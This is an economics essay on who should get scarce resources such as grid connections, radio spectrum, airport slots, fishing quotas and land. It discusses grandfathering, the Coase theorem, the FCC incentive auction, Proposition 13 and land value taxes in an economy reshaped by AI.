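Automation also weakens the moral argument for first claims. Locke counted "the turfs my servant has cut" as the master's property, so he would presumably have given a robot's owner whatever land the robot fenced. But part of the appeal of homesteading is that the owner worked for the land. If one person's machines could fence a whole county overnight, little of that appeal would remain, and the first claim would go to whoever already owned the most machines.

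### The queue for electricity

Developers already race for places in line to connect to the electricity grid, because a place is valuable and cheap to get. Grid capacity can grow, unlike land, but only slowly. Stanciuc's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (2026) reports that requests from very large users in Texas rose from 48 gigawatts in 2023 to 474 in 2026, more than five times the state's record demand. BNN Bloomberg's *Texas’ halt on powering data centres reflects U.S. reckoning over ‘ghost’ demand* (2026) reports that Reuters counted over 700 gigawatts of such requests across parts of the Midwest, the Mid-Atlantic and the South. That is more than ten times what American data centres now use.

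Much of this demand is probably not real. Stanciuc explains that a developer can file for several sites and build on only one. Like homesteaders who settled before the railway arrived, honest developers also have to file early, because a rival who filed a speculative request two years sooner may be ahead of them in the queue.

Land prices show how much a connection is worth. Bisnow's *The Great Gold Rush* cites a broker who said that Texas land with power available sells for about $800,000 an acre, compared with $2,500 to $10,000 for sites that nobody has studied. The studies typically cost up to $400,000 in total. A connection would raise the value of 100 acres by at least $79 million, so paying for the studies is worthwhile even if the chance of success is about one in 200.

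In Britain, contracted demand in the queue for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025. Ofgem, the energy regulator, found that some developers secure land, planning permission and a connection in order to sell them as a package. Some need to sell only one of their many projects to make a good return. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers also converted at least 9 gigawatts of requests for batteries into requests for data centres.

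Regulators in both countries are replacing "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", under which a project keeps its place only if it can show progress. Britain's system operator, NESO, did this in December 2025, cutting a queue of over 700 gigawatts to 283 gigawatts of power stations and storage plus 99 gigawatts of large users (*Unveiling the new project pipeline to deliver Clean Power by 2030*). A shorter queue has not made connection dates reliable. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that 210 of the 340 projects with a protected date will have the date or the connection point changed.

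American regulators adopted the "first ready" principle for power stations in 2023. In October 2025 the energy secretary proposed similar deposits, readiness tests and withdrawal penalties for large electricity users, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator told six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for data centres (Department of Energy, 2026).

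Texas, which runs its own grid, went further. Its governor called for an audit of every data centre in the queue, Walton (2026) reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. Walton later reported that the grid operator had set itself a deadline of 10 December 2026 to check hundreds of proposals before connections resume. The Dallas utility Oncor holds 293 gigawatts of data centre requests, nearly nine times its record load. It put forward only 45 gigawatts for the state's new process, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026).

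Financial requirements have so far worked better than requirements to show that a project is ready. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) found little sign that strict readiness rules speed up connections, though most of these rules are very new. Ohio Power's financial terms for large users cut its pipeline from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. When Exelon, another American utility, asked developers for more collateral, 40% of its likely data centre demand dropped out.

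A returnable deposit costs serious developers much less than it costs speculators. Ofgem has proposed a commitment fee of between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt for data centres above 40 megawatts. Developers would get the money back when they connect and lose it if they drop out. At the lower rate, a 100-megawatt project must commit £23.75 million. Excluding the cost of tying up that money, a developer with a 90% chance of finishing expects to lose about £2.4 million, and one with a 10% chance about £21 million. The deposit deters speculators, as the requirement to farm for five years once did, but AI can't make it cheaper as it can paperwork or ploughing. It does favour firms that can borrow easily.

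A deposit doesn't settle which of two serious projects gets a connection they both want, though. Some places leave that choice to officials. BloombergNEF reports that Singapore favours projects that meet national objectives, Spain ranks them by sustainability, and German grid operators look at how advanced each project is. None of the three considers price, but the French power company EDF does when it offers sites to data centre developers.

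## Should existing holders keep what they have?

When Britain reordered its queue for grid connections, 340 projects kept a protected date. Most reforms include some grandfathering like this because somebody is already using the resource when the government writes a new rule.

One argument for grandfathering is that people made plans under the old rule. A fisher borrows to buy a boat, and a satellite company launches satellites that work on only one set of frequencies. If the government takes away the fishing ground or the frequencies, the boat and the satellites lose most of their value. Many holders also paid full price for their rights, so they have had no windfall to give back.

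Reform may also need the holders' consent. Suppose a new fishing rule would bring a million people 10 each and cost 100 boat owners 50,000 each. The public would gain 10 million and the owners would lose 5 million, so the rule is worth having. But the owners will fight hard to avoid losing 50,000 each, and hardly anyone will campaign to gain 10. If the government gives the owners fishing rights worth 6 million in total, they gain 1 million overall and have a reason to support the rule, and the public still gains 4 million.

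### Does it matter who starts with it?

In 1960 Coase generalized the argument about trading that he had made for radio. Other economists turned it into the Coase theorem, under which a resource ends up with whoever values it most, regardless of who had it first, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Suppose a runway slot is worth 50 to one airline and 80 to another. If the second airline starts with the slot, it keeps it, and if the first does, the second buys it for between 50 and 80. The second airline uses the slot either way, and the starting allocation affects only how much money each airline ends up with.

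Under the Coase theorem, grandfathering does no harm to efficiency. But the theorem applies equally if an orbital slot starts with a stranger or the public, so giving the rent to present users needs another justification. Coase also thought that bargaining is often expensive, so in practice it matters how long resale takes to correct a bad initial allocation.

Georgia's land lotteries provide an unusually good test of the Coase theorem. Before each draw, surveyors divided the area into equal parcels, of 490 acres in some places and 40 in others. Winners could sell at once, so under the theorem the parcel size the surveyors chose should soon have stopped mattering. *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) examines one page of tax records from Lowndes County, where the parcels were 490 acres. Ten years after the draw, seven of the 20 local farms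 listed were still exactly 490 acres, and another nine were a simple multiple or fraction of that.

To follow the effect of parcel size on farm size for longer, the study compared the lottery counties with counties up to 200 kilometres away, where settlers had acquired land gradually. As late as 1880, each extra acre in the surveyors' parcels still meant about one extra acre in the average farm. The effect had halved by 1900 and disappeared by the middle of the twentieth century, about 150 years after the first lotteries. In the late nineteenth century, the wrong farm sizes made land in the lottery counties worth about 20% less, assuming that farms in the neighbouring counties were close to the right size.

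Alabama and Florida also had rectangular grids, yet farm sizes there adjusted much faster. This was because every parcel in Georgia had an owner from the first day. A Georgia farmer who wanted 600 acres had to buy part of a neighbour's 490, which left the neighbour with too little unless the next farmer along would sell as well. In Alabama, a farmer could often buy unclaimed land next door from the government.

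Whole parcels changed hands much more easily, and the market moved them to the people who would pay most. *Peopling the Land by Lottery?* (Weiman 1991) found that large slaveholders bought up the best cotton land, often before they moved there, and pushed small farmers onto poorer soil.

Resale can also work quickly once the law allows it. Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase* describes a study of land in southern California that the US government had divided block by block between the Agua Caliente tribe and a non-Indian owner. Limits on selling, mortgaging and leasing the tribe's blocks meant people built very few homes there, while the other blocks filled up. After the government relaxed the limits in 1959, the number and value of homes on the tribe's blocks caught up. Unlike the Georgia farmers, builders there could deal with one owner at a time and didn't have to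 redraw a whole district.

### Why a willing buyer and seller can fail to agree

Bargaining can fail even with one buyer, one seller and a single item. Suppose a television station would give up its licence for 40 and a phone company would pay up to 60, but neither knows the other's figure. The company has a reason to understate what the licence is worth to it, and the station has a reason to hold out for more. If the company won't go above 35 and the station won't go below 65, there is no sale, and they miss a combined gain of 20.

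An outsider could give both sides a reason to report truthfully by charging the company the station's reported minimum and paying the station the company's reported maximum. The company then can't lower its price by understating its value, and the station can't raise its payment by exaggerating its minimum, so telling the truth is best for both, as in a second-price auction. But the company pays 40 and the station receives 60, so the outsider has to provide the other 20, which is the entire gain from the deal.

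Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if neither side can be sure a sale would benefit both, no procedure produces a sale every time one is worthwhile unless somebody puts in outside money. Charging both sides a fee to take part would raise that money, but people who expected to gain little would stay away.

The loss need not be large. If each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. That misses 44% of the worthwhile sales but captures 84% of the total benefit, because the missed sales are the ones with the least to gain. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that at least half of the gains can always be captured if the median buyer values the item more than the median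 seller does. With many buyers and sellers, the loss shrinks towards zero, which *Efficient Bilateral Trade* credits to a long line of theorists. Resale should therefore work well for standard items that many people trade, and less well for a corner plot with one owner.

The losses grow when a buyer needs several sellers. If a developer needs ten plots with different owners and has a 90% chance of reaching a deal with each, the chance of getting all ten is only about 35%. The real chance is probably lower, because each owner can hold out for much of the project's value.

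### Paying television stations to leave

American television stations originally got their channels free. In 1997 the FCC lent each a second channel, also free, so that it could broadcast in digital while older sets still received the analogue signal. Some estimates put the value of the loan as high as $70 billion. Congress wanted each station to return one channel by 2006, but let stations wait until 85% of local households could receive digital. The main stations stopped analogue broadcasting only in June 2009. In 2008 the government raised about $19 billion by auctioning the frequencies it was due to get back.

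Each station kept a digital channel, although most households by then watched through cable or satellite. Phone companies wanted more of the band, but private deals would have run into the same trouble Georgia's farmers had. A phone network needs the same clear block of frequencies across a whole region, so hundreds of stations would have had to sell or change channels together. In 2012 Congress allowed the FCC to organise the exchange, but left each station free to refuse to sell.

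The FCC began with a reverse auction. It offered each station a high price to go off the air, and a smaller amount to move to a less desirable channel, then lowered its offers each round. A station that accepted the price for going off the air could still broadcast by sharing another station's channel. A station that found the price too low could drop out and keep broadcasting.

Suppose a city has five stations but room for only three after the band shrinks. The stations would accept 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to go off the air. The FCC's offer starts at 60 and falls. The stations that want 50, 40 and 30 drop out in turn as the offer passes those amounts, and they stay on the air. They fill the available room, so the offer freezes and the FCC buys out the other two for 30 each, although they would have accepted 10 and 20. No station gains by dropping out before the offer falls to the least it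 would accept, and none can hold up the project alone, because the FCC can buy a different one.

Before each price cut, software checked that the FCC could still find the station a channel that wouldn't interfere with the other stations that were staying. This check is called repacking. After the sale, the remaining stations moved to channels closer together, which left a continuous block at the top of the band.

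Phone companies then bid for that block in a forward auction, in which prices rise. Their bids had to cover the payments to stations and the cost of moving the remaining stations. When the bids fell short, the FCC tried to clear less spectrum and ran both auctions again, and it succeeded on the fourth attempt.

| Stage | Megahertz to clear | Payments the stations required | Phone companies' bids |
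|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 | $10.05 billion | $19.8 billion |

The stations' total price fell by almost nine-tenths, while the amount of spectrum fell by only a third. In crowded cities, clearing the last few channels probably meant buying almost every station that would sell, including very expensive ones. TV Technology's *FCC Reveals Losing Bids, Bidders in TV Incentive Auction* reports that 858 stations offered to give up spectrum, at prices totaling $187 billion.

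The FCC bought spectrum from 175 stations. The largest payment, $304 million, went to a Christian broadcaster's station in Chicago, according to Analysys Mason's *The US incentive auction and what it means for spectrum auctions* (2017). Epstein, the FCC official who led the project, said that 145 of the 175 had agreed to go off the air. The FCC set aside $1.75 billion for the costs of moving stations to new channels, and more than $7 billion was left for the Treasury. Nearly 1,000 other stations had to change channels over 39 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TV Broadcast Incentive Auction*.

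About half of the phone companies' money therefore went to firms giving up spectrum that the government had originally handed out free. Some of these firms had bought their stations recently, though, and private equity firms had bought dozens in the hope of selling them in this auction. An owner of several stations could keep one out of the auction to raise the price of the others, and the economist Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues estimated that this could add substantially to the cost of buying stations out. But the auction transferred a whole band within about five years of the law that authorised it, without taking a licence from anyone who refused to sell.

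### The price of two years

The FCC also had to move satellite companies out of the C-band, which they used to send programmes to television and radio stations. Its usual approach had been to make newcomers pay existing users' moving costs, a policy that the FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026) traces to a 1992 order. The policy protects users' investments but does not give them a share of the rent.

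The satellite companies wanted more, and had proposed selling the frequencies directly to phone companies. The FCC chose a public auction instead, and offered the companies $9.7 billion if they moved two years ahead of the deadline. This was in addition to their moving costs, which the FCC estimated at up to $5.2 billion. The Code of Federal Regulations section *Accelerated relocation payment* sets out the shares, including $4.87 billion for Intelsat and $3.97 billion for SES.

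All the companies could use the whole band, so none of them could deliver clear frequencies alone. SpaceNews reported that the early move would go ahead only if companies due at least 80% of the money took part, so Intelsat and SES could each have blocked it, but both accepted. SES later claimed $1.8 billion from Intelsat, arguing that the two had agreed to split the money equally. Both had finished clearing by August 2023, before the final deadline, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat and SES Complete C-Band Spectrum Clearing* (2023).

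Whether $9.7 billion was too much depends on how much it was worth to get the band two years sooner. Phone companies paid about $91 billion for it, counting their bids and the early-move payments. At 5% interest, getting it two years sooner was worth about 9% of that, or roughly $8.4 billion. The satellite companies therefore received about as much as the phone companies gained from the earlier move. Phone customers gained as well, so the deal may still have been good for the public.

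The FCC adopted a similar plan for the upper C-band in July 2026. SES (2026), which has since bought Intelsat, expects about $5.6 billion if it meets deadlines in 2030 and 2031. Eutelsat is due $504 million, according to SatNews' *FCC Approves Upper C-Band Order, Allocating $5.6 Billion to SES* (2026). The FCC (2026) describes the incentives as roughly in line with the earlier ones, given the smaller amount of spectrum. The two payments total about $38 million for each megahertz the FCC will auction, compared with about $35 million last time. The earlier payments may have set a minimum for what satellite companies would accept.

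### EchoStar's spectrum

EchoStar shows how resale works when a holder can wait. Its subsidiary Dish spent more than $3 billion on 40 megahertz of satellite frequencies, according to Satellite Today's *Dish Closes DBSD, TerreStar Acquisitions; Prepares for FCC Spectrum NPRM* (2012). Later in 2012 the FCC changed the licences so that Dish could use the frequencies for an ordinary mobile network on the ground. CommLawBlog's *Administrative Alchemy Yields Gold for DISH* (2013) reported that the change raised their value from a little over $2 billion to about $8 billion.

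Dish had paid for its satellite rights, but it received the ground-network rights free. The FCC judged that the two services would interfere if different firms owned them. That was a reason for one firm to hold both rights, but it didn't rule out charging Dish for the second.

The company then made little use of much of its spectrum. The FCC kept extending the company's deadlines for building a network (Haas, *What did the public gain from EchoStar's spectrum gamble?*). In 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened to revoke the licences, and Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026) concluded that the threat had essentially forced EchoStar to sell. AT&T agreed to pay $23 billion for 50 megahertz. Under terms EchoStar (2025) announced that September, SpaceX agreed to pay about $17 billion, up to half of it in its own shares,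 for the former satellite frequencies and a neighbouring block. SpaceX later added $2.6 billion in shares for another block.

Analysts estimate EchoStar's profit on the AT&T sale at about $9 billion, and Haas estimates it at around $10 billion. The gain on the $17 billion SpaceX sale was larger, since that spectrum had cost about $4.6 billion. Over twelve or thirteen years, that is a return of about 11% a year before deducting any spending on networks, which is less than American shares earned over the same period. Much of the gain came in 2012, when the FCC widened the licences.

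The public's loss from the delay is harder to measure. The FCC (2026) says that AT&T, under special permission, used some of the frequencies at 23,000 sites within weeks of announcing the deal, and that 5G download speeds rose by up to 80%. AT&T already had the towers and the customers, so much of this spectrum could probably have been useful years earlier. In other cases, an owner may be right to hold back a resource for a better future use, such as a plot of land beside a planned railway.

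Resale may not protect others who relied on the holder. EchoStar left more than $9 billion of contracts with mobile tower companies unpaid, according to Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026). The FCC made EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion for claims.

### Airport slots, fish and carbon

At busy airports, an airline needs a slot, which is permission to land or take off at a particular time. Under the 80/20 rule, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time keeps them for the same season next year. Slots that airlines give up go into a pool, and European rules offer half of the pool to newcomers first. British Airways holds about half of the slots at Heathrow, and the pool there is nearly empty, so newcomers mostly have to buy slots from other airlines. In 2016, Oman Air reportedly paid another airline $75 million for one pair of early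 morning slots.

The 80% condition is meant to prevent hoarding, but it can waste fuel. It makes sense for an airline to fly almost empty planes through a bad season to keep a slot pair worth $50 million. Airlines flew nearly empty planes in early 2020, as the pandemic spread, until regulators suspended the rule.

The United States made takeoff and landing slots at four busy airports tradable in 1986, after giving most of them to the airlines that already used them. Resale doesn't appear to have helped newcomers at Chicago's O'Hare, where the share held by American and United rose from 66% to 87% within ten years, according to a 1996 report by the General Accounting Office, the federal audit agency. Large airlines may use slots better, because their passengers can change planes there. But they also gain from keeping rivals out, and a high price for a slot could reflect either reason.

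Fishing quotas have a stronger record. Alaska used to cap the total halibut catch and let boats race for it. By the early 1990s, the season in the main areas lasted only two or three days a year. In 1995 regulators gave each boat owner a share of the catch based on past landings, and the season grew to about eight months. Christopher Costello and colleagues (2008) compared more than 11,000 fisheries around the world and found that fisheries with such shares were about half as likely to have collapsed.

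Those benefits come from secure shares, which a government could also sell or rent out. Most governments gave them away to get the boat owners' agreement. Iceland gave owners cod quotas based on catches in the previous three years. Those quotas later became very valuable, but crew members who had worked on the same boats received nothing. In 2007 the UN Human Rights Committee sided with two Icelandic fishermen who had fished without a quota, because the original holders had kept a public resource as something close to permanent property. Young fishers now have to borrow to buy quotas that the previous generation got free.

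When New Zealand introduced fishing quotas in 1986, it allocated them based on recent commercial catch, which left out older Māori rights to the fisheries. Homesteading had also left out earlier claims. Māori went to court, and a 1992 settlement included 20% of the quota for any species added later and money to buy half of the country's largest fishing company.

Carbon permits produced a windfall within months. The European Union launched its carbon market in 2005 and gave power companies most of their permits free. A coal plant that emits a tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour uses up a permit it could otherwise sell for, say, €20, so it runs only if the price of electricity covers that €20, whether or not it paid for the permit. Customers paid more, and the companies kept the difference. In 2008 the research firm Point Carbon, working for the environmental group WWF, estimated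 the windfall at €23 billion to €71 billion in five countries over the next five years.

Since 2013 most European power companies have had to buy their permits. Before then, governments gave away far more permits than they needed to win the companies' consent. Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder estimated in 2001 that, in the United States, giving away a small percentage of permits would fully protect the profits of fossil fuel firms, because those firms could pass most of the cost on to customers. Free permits also gave companies a reason to keep old plants running, because in many countries a company lost its permits if it shut a plant down.

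### Claiming early

Grandfathering rewards whoever uses the resource during the qualifying period. If people know that period in advance, they will use more of the resource than they otherwise would. Suppose a fishery catches 10,000 tonnes a year, and the government plans to hand out quota worth 200 million in proportion to next year's catch. Each tonne earns the boat's owner about 20,000 in quota, on top of perhaps 2,000 for the fish. Owners will send boats out even if catching an extra tonne costs 15,000. This wastes money and damages the stock that the quota was meant to protect.

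A regulator can avoid this by counting only past years, as Iceland did. The FCC similarly froze new applications for C-band ground stations in April 2018, almost two years before it decided how to clear the band. But a past cut-off leaves out people who invested in good faith after it.

After several reforms that reward past use, people also come to expect the next one, and they start building up a history of using resources that nobody rations yet. Anyone who thinks governments will one day limit the number of satellites and favour existing operators has a reason to file for orbits now.

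### Proposition 13

California's property tax favors people who have owned their homes for a long time. Proposition 13, which voters passed in 1978, limits the basic tax to 1% of a property's assessed value. That value can rise by no more than 2% a year until the property changes hands, when officials reset it to the market price. A house that last sold in 1980, for $100,000, has an assessed value of at most about $249,000 in 2026, so its owner pays up to about $2,490 a year. If the identical house next door sells for $1.2 million, the buyer pays $12,000 a year.

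Stephanie Nordlinger bought a house in Los Angeles in 1988 and paid about $1,700 a year in property tax, while neighbours who had owned similar houses since 1975 paid about $358 under Proposition 13. She challenged the difference, and the Supreme Court ruled against her in 1992, partly because a buyer knows the tax in advance and can decide not to buy, while an existing owner who faces a higher bill has already bought. This reliance argument has some force for a retired couple on a fixed income. It is much weaker for a company that has owned a city-centre car park since 1975, which Proposition 13 also protects.

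A carbon permit keeps its value when its owner sells it, but a Californian who sells a house loses its low tax. If the owner of the 1980 house moved to an equally expensive home nearer a new job, their tax would rise by about $9,500 a year, equivalent at 5% interest to a one-off charge of about $190,000. The economists Nada Wasi and Michelle White found in 2005 that Proposition 13 had made Californians stay longer in their homes, especially in the expensive coastal cities. For decades, children could also inherit their parents' low assessment, even on a house they rented out. In 2020, voters limited this to homes the children live in and capped the benefit.

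The protected group keeps gaining members, because everyone who buys a house starts to benefit as soon as prices rise by more than 2% a year. In the same 2020 election, voters rejected, by 52% to 48%, a measure that would have taxed most large commercial properties at their market value and left the rules for homes unchanged.

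## Can a land value tax share the gains without reallocating the land?

Proposition 13 lets long-standing owners keep most of the rise in the value of their sites. A land value tax would also let them keep their land, but it would collect part of every site's rent each year, regardless of when the owner bought it.

### Paine's ground rent and George's single tax

Thomas Paine thought that people who farm a field own only what they add to it, whereas Locke held that they come to own the field itself. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Paine argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone, so anyone who encloses part of it owes the community "a ground-rent". He wanted to use this rent to pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. The rich would be paid too, because the money was compensation for a lost right and not charity. He proposed to raise it through a 10% charge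 on estates at death, when no living owner would have to give anything up.

Henry George's *Progress and Poverty* (1879) argued that poverty persisted in cities that were growing richer because landowners can charge more as a place becomes more productive, although they did nothing to make it so. In Doucet's modern example, when a city's wages and rents rise, a daycare business must charge parents more to cover both, and most of the increase goes to its landlord.

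George's single tax would leave landowners their titles, take the full annual rent of every site, and replace all taxes on labour and capital. "It is not necessary to confiscate land; it is only necessary to confiscate rent," he wrote. Economists disagree about whether such a tax could pay for a modern government, but many, on the left and the right, consider a land tax one of the best taxes.

Alaska already pays a dividend like Paine's from another natural resource. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund, and since 1982 it has paid every eligible resident an equal sum each year, recently between $1,000 and a little over $3,000.

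### Why the tax doesn't shrink the supply

The shop rents for 250 a year, of which 150 pays for the building and 100 is rent for the site. If the government taxes the building at 30 a year, a developer needs 180 a year from the building to break even, instead of 150. Developers then put up fewer buildings, and tenants pay higher rents.

Now suppose the tax of 30 falls on the site. The landlord can't pass it on by charging 280, because if any tenant were willing to pay that much, the landlord would have asked for it already. The tax hasn't made the location any better or removed a competing site from the market. Leaving the shop empty wouldn't reduce the tax. The landlord pays the 30 and keeps 70 of the rent.

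This depends on the tax being the same whatever the owner does with the site. If officials raise the bill when an owner puts up a better building, they are taxing the building. They also have to avoid taking more than the rent. If they estimate a rent of 100 at 150 and take 80% of the estimate, the owner owes 120 and is better off abandoning the site.

For the same reason, a pure land tax does less to push idle land into use than its supporters often suggest. An owner who earns 40 a year from a car park on a site that could earn 100 already loses 60 a year by not building. A tax of 50 reduces both incomes equally, so the loss is still 60. The tax may force an owner who is short of cash to sell, but most of the incentive to build comes from cutting taxes on buildings at the same time.

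Landowners can recover a little of the tax through higher rents. Martin Feldstein showed in 1977 that when the tax lowers the value of land, people may put more of their savings into machines and buildings. This extra capital makes land more productive, which raises its rent somewhat.

### What the tax does to the price

Suppose the tax each year is a share t of the site's price P. A buyer receives the rent R, pays tP in tax, and gains gP as the price grows. Money earns r elsewhere, so buyers bid the price up until the net gain equals rP:

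R − tP + gP = rP

P = R/(r + t − g)

If a site rents for 100 a year, interest is 5% and no rent growth is expected, a 5% annual tax on the land's price halves that price from 2,000 to 1,000 and raises 50 a year, or half the rent. If rent is expected to grow 3% a year, the same tax cuts the price from 5,000 to about 1,430 and raises about 71 in the first year. A site whose value lies mostly in future rent loses a larger share of its price because the tax will rise with the rent.

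The tax also lowers the land price it is based on. To collect 90% of the rent on a site with no growth, the government would need a rate of 45%, which would cut the price to 200. A small error in the price would then cause a large error in the bill. A tax meant to take most of the rent, as George wanted, works better if officials assess the rent directly.

The effect of the tax depends heavily on whether it starts before or after people come to expect an AI boom. Without a tax, when expected growth rises from zero to 3%, the price rises by 3,000, to 5,000, and the owner gets the windfall. If a 5% tax is already in force, the price rises only from 1,000 to 1,430, a windfall of 430. If the government introduces the tax only after the price has reached 5,000, whoever owns the site that day loses about 3,570, even if they bought it the day before.

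Later owners lose nothing from the tax, because they buy at the lower price. In the example without growth, a buyer who borrows the full price of 1,000 pays 50 a year in interest and 50 in tax. Before the tax, they would have paid 100 a year in interest on a loan of 2,000. So the tax doesn't make a site cheaper to hold, but buyers need a smaller deposit.

Danish house buyers seem to make roughly this calculation. In 2007 Denmark merged 271 municipalities into 98, and each merged municipality had to adopt a single land tax rate. The rate rose for some homeowners and fell for others, for reasons that had little to do with their local housing market. In a 2018 study, Anne Kristine Høj, Mads Rahbek Jørgensen and Poul Schou used these changes to measure how the tax affects house prices. They found that prices fully reflected the present value of all future tax changes, assuming buyers discount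 the future at 2.3% a year.

At that rate, permanently raising the tax by 1,000 kroner a year lowers the price of a house by about 43,500 kroner. If buyers discount at 5%, the price should fall by only 20,000 kroner, which would mean that prices overreacted. Either way, the study is good evidence that whoever owns the house when the tax changes bears the cost.

### Recent buyers and retired owners

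George opposed compensating landowners. He thought they had never had a right to future rents, so the public should not have to pay them for losing those rents. Denying compensation is hard on a family that used its wages to buy a site last year at the full market price. If the family borrowed 4,000 to buy the site for 5,000 and a new tax cuts its price to 1,430, the family owes far more than the site is worth, and the bank can't recover the full loan by selling it.

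Delaying the tax reduces the landowner's initial loss. If the government announces today that a 5% tax will start in ten years, the price of the site without growth falls from 2,000 to about 1,390, compared with 1,000 if the tax starts at once.

John Stuart Mill proposed taxing only future increases in land value. That suits gains from AI that prices don't yet reflect, since owners would keep the value they paid for and the public would share in the rest. But when Britain tried this in 1909, with a 20% tax on increases in site values, officials had to value every plot in the country. Parliament repealed the tax in 1920, after it had cost more to run than it raised.

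Retired owners may have a valuable site and little income. A government can let them postpone the tax until they sell or die and charge interest on the debt, as British Columbia does for owners aged 55 and over. Denmark has long lent pensioners money for their property taxes. Suppose a retired owner's site is worth $600,000 and the tax is 2%, or $12,000 a year. After 20 years at 5% interest, the debt is about $397,000, still less than the site's value. With a 5% tax, the debt would exceed the site's value after about 14 years if that value stayed flat. Postponement works for moderate rates, but a tax close to George's would also need an exemption or a dividend.

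### Taxing land when wages fade

Governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages. If workers earn 60% of national income and the government taxes that at 30%, it collects 18% of national income. If workers' share falls to 10%, the same tax collects 3%. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that even the best-designed labour tax raises almost no revenue relative to output as labour's share of income approaches zero.

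They expect taxes on consumption to take over, and they prove that such a tax is partly a tax on land. In an economy without wages, people pay for what they consume from their starting wealth and from the rents of fixed resources. A consumption tax that adds 25% to prices takes 20% of their total spending, so it has the same effect as a 20% tax on rents combined with a one-off 20% tax on starting wealth.

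Korinek and Lockwood's model supports taxing land directly when the government can't raise the consumption tax high enough, for example because of evasion. The best land tax rate is higher than the current one as long as an extra dollar matters less, on average, to people who own more land. They also list spectrum rights and orbital slots as things to tax. They warn that some resources only look fixed. Taxing rare earth deposits heavily, for instance, could discourage companies from looking for more.

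In a more extreme case, AI companies reinvest nearly everything they earn, so a consumption tax would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood then turn to taxing the AI systems' capital, with much higher rates on any identifiable rents. A company that filled a city with automated laboratories and never paid a dividend would still owe tax on its land.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published the best-known plan of this kind, *Moore's Law for Everything*, in 2021. Each year, large companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would get an equal payout in cash and shares. Altman projected about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults within a decade, assuming that company and land values roughly doubled.

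The land half of Altman's plan would pay out less than it seems to, because the tax would lower land prices. Altman put American private land at about $30 trillion. A 2.5% tax would raise $750 billion, or $3,000 per adult, if prices didn't change. By the formula, with 5% interest and no growth in rents, prices fall by a third and the payout drops to $2,000. If buyers had been counting on 3% growth, prices fall by 56% and the payout starts at about $1,330, though it would then grow with rents.

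How much a land tax could raise in an AI economy depends on how easily machines and buildings can replace land. Suppose everything except land grows tenfold and the tax takes 80% of all rent. The tax would collect 27% of national income if land is hard to replace, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only 1.3% if it is easy to replace, with an elasticity of 2. A land tax would therefore raise the most if land became the bottleneck that Korinek and Stiglitz feared, and very little if Trammell is right that it won't.

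More recent proposals cover more than land in the everyday sense. Doucet reports that Aksel Sterri, a co-founder of the Norwegian think tank Langsikt, wants governments to think about the AI era in George's terms. Norway has long treated natural resources this way. It takes 78% of oil companies' profits from its waters and saves much of the money in a national fund.

### Pittsburgh's split rate

Pittsburgh taxed land more heavily than buildings for most of the twentieth century. Under a 1913 state law, it gradually moved to a split rate, taxing land at twice the rate on buildings. In 1979 and 1980 the city needed money and raised the land rate until it was more than five times the building rate. The county and the school district kept ordinary property taxes, so the gap between owners' total tax rates on land and buildings was smaller.

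In a 1997 study, Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab compared building permits in Pittsburgh with those in other industrial cities of the region. The average yearly value of Pittsburgh's permits was about 70% higher in the 1980s than in the previous two decades. Across the group of 15 cities, it fell by about 14%.

Oates and Schwab traced the start of the boom mainly to a shortage of downtown office space rather than to the tax. They thought the tax had helped by letting the city raise revenue without increasing other taxes that would have discouraged building. This fits the theory that a land tax doesn't discourage construction but doesn't cause much of it either. Pittsburgh is only one city, though, and it was also giving tax breaks to new buildings at the time, so its experience can't settle the question.

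Pittsburgh replaced its split rate with a single rate in 2001, after many homeowners' tax bills jumped. The county had just reassessed property after years of neglect, which sharply raised the recorded value of their land, and the tax rate on land was high. Altoona, also in Pennsylvania, went further and taxed only land from 2011, but its council voted to drop the policy five years later.

### New laws in Germany and America

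Germany's constitutional court struck down the national property tax rules in 2018 because they relied on values from 1964 in the west and 1935 in the east. Most states replaced them with a tax on land and buildings. Baden-Württemberg has taxed only land since January 2025.

Officials there multiply a plot's area by a published value per square metre for its neighbourhood, which local committees of valuers estimate from land sales. A home on 500 square metres at €600 each has a site value of €300,000. The state applies a rate of 0.13% and takes off 30% because the plot is residential, which leaves €273. The municipality then multiplies this by a percentage it chooses. At 160%, the owner pays about €437 a year.

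That is about 0.15% of the site's value, which would lower its price by less than 3% under the formula with 5% interest and no growth. Doucet reports that the tax survived a court challenge and calls its effective rate quite low. A state of 11 million people can therefore administer a land tax, but this one is too small to be much evidence of what a heavy one would do.

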